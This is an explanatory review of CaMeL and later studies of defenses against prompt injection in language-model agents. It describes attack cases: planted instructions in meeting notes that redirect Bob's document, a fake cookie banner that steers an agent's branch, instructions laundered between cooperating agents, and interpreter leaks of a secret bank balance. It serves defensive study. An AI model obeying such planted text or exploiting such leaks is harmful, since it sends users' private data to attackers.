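CaMeL limits the damage a fooled language model can do and leaves the model itself unchanged. This account draws on outside commentary and later studies of CaMeL, not on the CaMeL paper.

CaMeL builds on Willison's (2023) proposal, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to split an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads anything an outsider might have written. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them under placeholder names.

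Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to display VAR2. The privileged model plans all these steps without seeing the email's contents, so nothing in the email can make it send a message.

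Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

### The document for Bob

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains another problem that the CaMeL paper identifies, using the paper's example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan: find the notes, extract the name and the address, fetch the document and send it.

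The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address because the notes are untrusted. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the model may return the attacker's address instead. Every step then runs as planned, and the document goes to the attacker.

The attack corrupts the data flow, which is the information passed into each action. It does not change the control flow, which is the set of actions the agent takes and their order. The Dual LLM pattern protects only the control flow.

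### How CaMeL runs the request

CaMeL adds a way to track the data:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but no retrieved data.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools and the quarantined model when the program says so.
3. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value. These are tags that record where the value came from and who may read it.
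4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call.

In simplified form, the program for Bob's document might be:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
title = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
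send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The tags follow the data through the program. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the usual rule for systems of this kind: a value computed from several others inherits all their restrictions. If $z$ is computed from $x$ and $y$, it counts as trusted only if both of them do, and only people allowed to read both may read it:

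$$\mathrm{readers}(z) = \mathrm{readers}(x) \cap \mathrm{readers}(y)$$

The address in the example comes from the notes, so it is untrusted. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops at the last line and can ask the user to approve the address. It would stop even if the address were Bob's, because it tracks where the address came from but can't check whether it is correct.

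A different policy could allow the email if every recipient may already read the document. For a document $d$ and a set of recipients $R$, the condition is

$$R \subseteq \mathrm{readers}(d)$$

This rule would allow an email to Bob if he has access to the document, and block one to someone who doesn't. Someone has to choose between such rules for every tool.

### What the two kinds of protection cover

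Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues state the guarantees precisely in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). An agent has control-flow integrity if everything it does follows a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. CaMeL is designed to provide this even without policies. The policies protect the data flow, so without them Bob's document still goes to the attacker.

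Control-flow integrity also guarantees less than it seems to. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, which let the file's contents select any tool. Two planted instructions succeeded this way without the agent departing from its program, because the program already included the tool calls the attacker needed.

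CaMeL also assumes that the user, the privileged model and the tools are trustworthy. It does not protect a user who pastes an attacker's text into their own request. It also does not check whether a summary is true, so an attacker could still mislead an employee by sending an invoice email that gets a fake payment instruction into the summary. A model that resists injections would help here, and the Gemini report recommends combining CaMeL with model training.

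### Reception

Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, wrote that CaMeL "seems like an important advance", though most of his short post quotes a news article. Willison called it the first credible defense he had seen that didn't just add more AI, and he liked its use of capabilities and data flow analysis, which security engineers already understand. He also saw a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's device, and the company running the privileged model would never see the user's emails.

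Willison's main worry was the policies, which someone has to write and keep up to date. He admitted that after two decades in application security he still hadn't fully figured out Amazon's system for cloud permissions. If the policies are too strict, the agent keeps asking for approval, and people who see too many requests start saying yes to everything. The CaMeL paper concedes both points and, in a passage Willison quotes, says that prompt injections are not solved.

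In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) assess the design for use in large companies. They object that it trusts the user's prompt, doesn't inspect what the agent tells the user, and needs a separate policy for each tool, of which there may be hundreds. They also expect delays, since a task that passes ten emails to the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds.

Their best proposal is to sort actions by risk, which should reduce interruptions. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file might need a quick confirmation if untrusted data is involved, and sending money would need full checks and stronger approval. Their plan to screen prompts for suspicious phrases is weaker, because it brings back the kind of filter that adaptive attackers are good at evading. The paper also warrants some caution, because they work for a security company, say they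 can halve the delay but don't publish the tests, and list a different paper in their bibliography in place of CaMeL's.

### What the policies cost

According to Kolluri and colleagues, defenses of this type reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The loss can be larger. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two different models:

| Setting | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
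|---|---|---|
| No policies, no attack | 66.7% completed | 70.8% completed |
| Policies on, no attack | 37.5% completed | 37.5% completed |

No attack succeeded in any run that finished with the policies on, but a few did without them, including 3 of 141 on MiMo-v2.5 in the cases where the agent's plan could plausibly serve the attacker. The policies therefore stopped a small number of attacks, but they also removed almost half the agent's usefulness. The estimates are rough because there were only 16 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% extends nearly 27 points either way.

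Some of this loss is hard to avoid. Ma and colleagues point out that system-level defenses don't have to recognize an injection, but they need a clear statement of the agent's task. A user who says "pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and recipient to be determined by the file. Garby's group built an agent that can mark such data as acceptable before reading it. The agent completed 75% of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment was described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule based on where data comes from can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same file.

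Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think secured and undefended agents are usually compared unfairly. Researchers test the secured agent with no human help but let the undefended agent do anything, as if a person had approved every action. Real products limit what an agent can do without approval. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks the user before any tool call that does more than read.

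The group therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed on the tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the benchmark. FIDES, a Microsoft system similar to CaMeL, needed 18.8 and completed about as many tasks. With no approvals allowed, FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

This answers the complaint about fatigue well, at least for users who would otherwise approve everything, but less well for those who would rather let the agent run unsupervised and accept the risk. The experiment also tested FIDES, whose planner can choose to look at untrusted data and accept restrictions afterwards. CaMeL's planner can't do this, so the savings may not fully carry over to CaMeL.

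The studies discussed here used research code and benchmarks, and none describes a product that runs CaMeL. Google's deployed defenses include fixed rules about tool calls, but Google's posts don't describe them as tracking each value through a program, as CaMeL does.

### Leaks in the interpreter

The guarantees also depend on the interpreter tracking the data correctly. Tallam and Miller warned about side channels, in which information escapes through something the policies don't watch, such as the number of times a loop runs or whether an error occurs. Garby and colleagues found specific leaks in CaMeL's code. One involves a program of this form, where the bank balance is secret:

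```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(...)
```

If the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false, and the interpreter tags it as secret. The line that would change `rich` then never runs, so the interpreter never tags `rich` and still treats it as public. The email goes out, and the recipient can infer from its arrival that the balance is high.

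CaMeL can also leak data when it retries after a failure, because the retry loop sits outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. The group also found that inserting an untrusted value into text can make the result count as trusted.

An attacker can't simply put the program above in an email, because the privileged model would never read it. The text-insertion bug is more worrying because harmless programs often build sentences out of retrieved data. Programmers can fix individual bugs, but there is no mathematical proof that CaMeL has no others. Garby's group wrote a small programming language for agents and produced a computer-checked proof of a property called noninterference, which roughly means that changing a secret can't change what an outsider sees, apart from whether the program finishes.

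### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks a policy when the program reaches a tool call. If the policy blocks the call, the agent may already have spent a lot of time and money, or completed half of a task it can't finish. Some rules concern the whole program instead of one call. For example, a security team might require that every incident ticket an agent opens eventually be resolved or passed to a person, which can't be established by checking a single call.

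Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check between writing the program and running it. Their software converts the program into a map of the states it can pass through, then uses a standard verification tool to test every path against rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{open ticket} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{resolve or escalate}))$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path" and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". If the program breaks a rule, the tool produces an example of the violation, which the privileged model uses to write a better program.

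CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies the group examined. Most of the others depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can currently read a file. CaMeL and CaMeLoT reached the same decision on 59 of 75 AgentDojo tasks. The 75 exclude tasks where both systems' runs simply failed to do what the user wanted.

CaMeLoT also caught all seven unsafe programs in a security-team scenario, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The group wrote six of those programs to break rules that CaMeL can't express, so the result illustrates the idea but doesn't show how often the difference would matter. CaMeLoT treats uncertain data as untrusted, so it will sometimes reject a safe program, and it still relies on CaMeL for run-time checks.

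### Agents that use a screen

Writing the whole program in advance is harder when the agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr from the CaMeL paper, had the privileged model write a program with branches for what might appear, such as a login page or a cookie banner. The quarantined model then identifies which one is on the screen. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo.

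The group reports keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure covers 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defense, and it counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the defended agent completed 28.4%. Someone relying on repeated attempts for real work would need to recognize which one succeeded, and the failed ones would have to do no harm.

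Injected instructions can't add new actions to such a program, but false information can still affect which of the existing ones run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, they drew a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent's program included a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's site. Policies are little help because, unlike a call that sends email, a click at a given position has no fixed meaning. It might close a window or delete a file. The group tried two ways of cross-checking the quarantined model's observations, and attacks got past both.

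### Agents that give each other instructions

Peters-Gill and colleagues, again including Shumailov, asked whether a team of agents is safe if each one runs CaMeL. They built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. They then told the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

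The first two agents correctly treated the instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the message as a request from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added a call to send the email. The paper's term for this is boundary laundering, because the text becomes trusted just by passing from one agent to another.

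They also prove that this problem extends beyond one setup. If an agent can retrieve untrusted data and then call another agent, then under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, some legitimate request will make it put that data into the other agent's instructions. The second agent's plan then depends on something an outsider wrote, so the system as a whole loses its control-flow integrity.

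Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's privileged model. Anything derived from a tool's output travels separately, as a named value that the privileged model can use in a program but can't read. The interpreter blocks any call that puts such data in the instruction.

The group tested all this on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks on each of five models and no security policies:

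| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

An average of 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 attempts. That would be an excellent score for a filter, but it still refutes the guarantee, because a single success disproves the claim that no attack of a certain kind can work. All of the remaining successes came through the gap, and the 0.2% measures only how often these particular attacks exploited it. An attacker who knows that the gap exists can aim for it every time.

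For the same reason, the zeros in the last column are weak evidence that multi-CaMeL is secure. GPT-5.5 scored zero with no defense, and the authors warn against taking that to mean it is immune. The argument that untrusted text cannot enter another agent's instructions is better evidence. That argument assumes the interpreter tracks every value correctly, and multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw that Garby's group demonstrated with the bank balance.

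On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. A company that already uses CaMeL would therefore lose little by adding multi-CaMeL, while one starting with no defense would lose about 14 points even with the best models. Most of the failures happened because an agent had committed to a program before seeing the data and couldn't add a step when one turned out to be needed.

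Multi-CaMeL also assumes that each agent takes instructions from only one other agent. This assumption does not hold when agents message each other as equals or write to a shared memory, and the paper leaves open how to keep instructions and data apart in those cases.
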